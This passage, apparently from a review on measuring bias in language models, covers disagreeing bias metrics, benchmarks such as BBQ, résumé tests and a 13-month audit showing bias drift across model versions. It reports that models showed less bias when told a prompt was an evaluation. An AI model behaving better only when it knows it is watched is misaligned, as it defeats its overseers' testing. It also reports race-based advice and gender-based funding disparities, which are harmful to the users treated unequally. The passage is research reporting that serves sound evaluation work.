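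The three measures used to score the results can disagree. For example, if every story about a nurse has a female hero and every story about an engineer has a male one, the average tilt towards men is zero, but each occupation is as far from an even split as possible.

The 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 was the least biased of the three sizes on all the simple tests. On the realistic tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons, fewer than the three expected from picking a size at random. Results also differed among the realistic tasks, so a good result on bedtime stories is weak evidence of a good result on language exercises. Seven models and one kind of stereotype are too few to support a conclusion about all bias tests, but these results provide no reason to trust scores from simple tests.

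Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* that widely used bias evaluations rank the same models differently. In *BiasFreeBench*, Xu, He and colleagues (2025) object that many studies compare the probabilities models assign to biased and unbiased text, although users see only the models' answers. Their benchmark therefore uses those answers to compare four prompting methods and four training methods for reducing bias.

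Multiple-choice tests can also fail to measure bias in recent models. BBQ, a popular benchmark, includes questions that don't give enough information to choose between two people, so the right answer is "unknown". In *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 gave that answer every time, so no bias score could be calculated for those questions. An employer who asks for a shortlist, however, needs the model to choose between people.

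Demir and colleagues' experiment shows how this can mislead someone evaluating a training method. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model looked less biased on BBQ, even though its free-form answers had become worse on every measure of even-handedness. One of their alternative methods, which matched the model's next-word probabilities across the paired prompts, did well on multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests but poorly on free-form answers. When asked how to reach a savings goal, the resulting model told a white user that race had no bearing on it, but sent a Black user to Black-led institutions and churches for workshops and loan assistance.

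More realistic tests can also give wrong results. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) warns that a language model asked to write two versions of a résumé may change the apparent qualifications along with the group. That difference in qualifications would then be counted as bias, or would hide real bias. Swapping only the name, as Karvonen and Marks did, avoids this problem.

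A model may also behave better if it recognizes that it is being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that telling models a prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced their bias towards their own values in one task. Most of the models showed little sign of suspecting a test without being told. The bias didn't involve race or sex, so the result is only a reason to check whether the same thing happens in hiring tests.

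### One audit repeated over 13 months

New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) examined whether an audit's result stays accurate that long when a company rents its language model from a provider. In the study, language models decided whether to invest in a start-up, and how much. The founders differed only in their names, which signalled gender and origin, and in their universities.

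The audit ran in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 calls to models from five providers. Each run tested 216 founder profiles 25 times each. Facchini tested the models as the providers supplied them, with no fairness correction, so the study can't show whether a correction's effect lasts.

The table gives the advantage of founders from elite universities over other founders, and of women over men, in standard deviations of the amount invested. The university advantage serves as a large effect to track over time. Having attended an elite university isn't a sensitive attribute, and Facchini doesn't claim that favouring these founders is unfair.

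| Comparison | Elite university | Women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, September 2025 → September 2026 | 0.47 → 0.37 | 0.18 → 0.22 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September → October 2026 | 0.71 → 0.88 | 0.41 → 0.50 |
| GPT-4.1 → GPT-5.6 Sol, same day | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.22 → 0.15 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → 3.7 Flash, a year apart | 0.42 → 0.41 | 0.22 → 0.25 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 → V4 Pro, a year apart | 0.24 → 0.77 | 0.19 → 0.54 |
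| Mistral Large 2411 → 2512, a year apart | 0.23 → 0.51 | 0.07 → 0.19 |

#### The same name

Of the four models Facchini tested in 2025, only GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name a year later. With identical prompts, the overall pattern of nine effects had changed (p = 0.005). The 0.30 advantage that French names had over white American names in 2025 had disappeared. Another run five weeks later showed no further detectable change.

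It is less certain which effects changed. The test used only six names for each origin, so even thousands of calls to the model don't show how it would treat other French names. Once Facchini allowed for this and for the number of tests, no single change in GPT-4.1 was statistically significant. The 2025 records also omit the model name that the server returned, so the model has to be identified from the code that made the calls.

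The evidence that individual effects changed is stronger for Claude Fable 5.1. The advantages it gave to elite universities and to women both grew significantly in only five weeks, even after the same corrections. But Facchini ran the October test only once, and the model's answers varied more in the later part of that run. Outputs alone can't show whether a provider altered the model, its safety filters or the servers.

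#### Replacements

Each replacement model's overall pattern differed from its predecessor's. All of them still favoured women and candidates from elite universities, but how strongly was hard to predict. After correction for all the comparisons, only DeepSeek's increases in these two advantages were statistically significant.

DeepSeek's advantage for elite founders also shifted from how much they received toward how often they were funded. The old model funded them 7 percentage points more often than others and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. The new one funded them 33 points more often but gave them only about €9,000 more. A fund that had corrected the amounts in the old model would have missed most of the disparity in the new one.

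The standardized figures can also mislead. Mistral's elite advantage fell from about €24,000 to €20,000, but its standardized value doubled because the new model's amounts vary much less.

#### Notice of changes

Customers may get little warning of such changes. Facchini found stated notice periods of up to six months, but no contract that guaranteed a stable model. Mistral and OpenAI each gave three months' notice of a model's retirement, although the notice period in their policies was six months. Since 8 October 2026, Google has redirected requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to version 3.8, a change it announced in its online changelog.

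A company that runs an open model on its own computers decides when that model changes.
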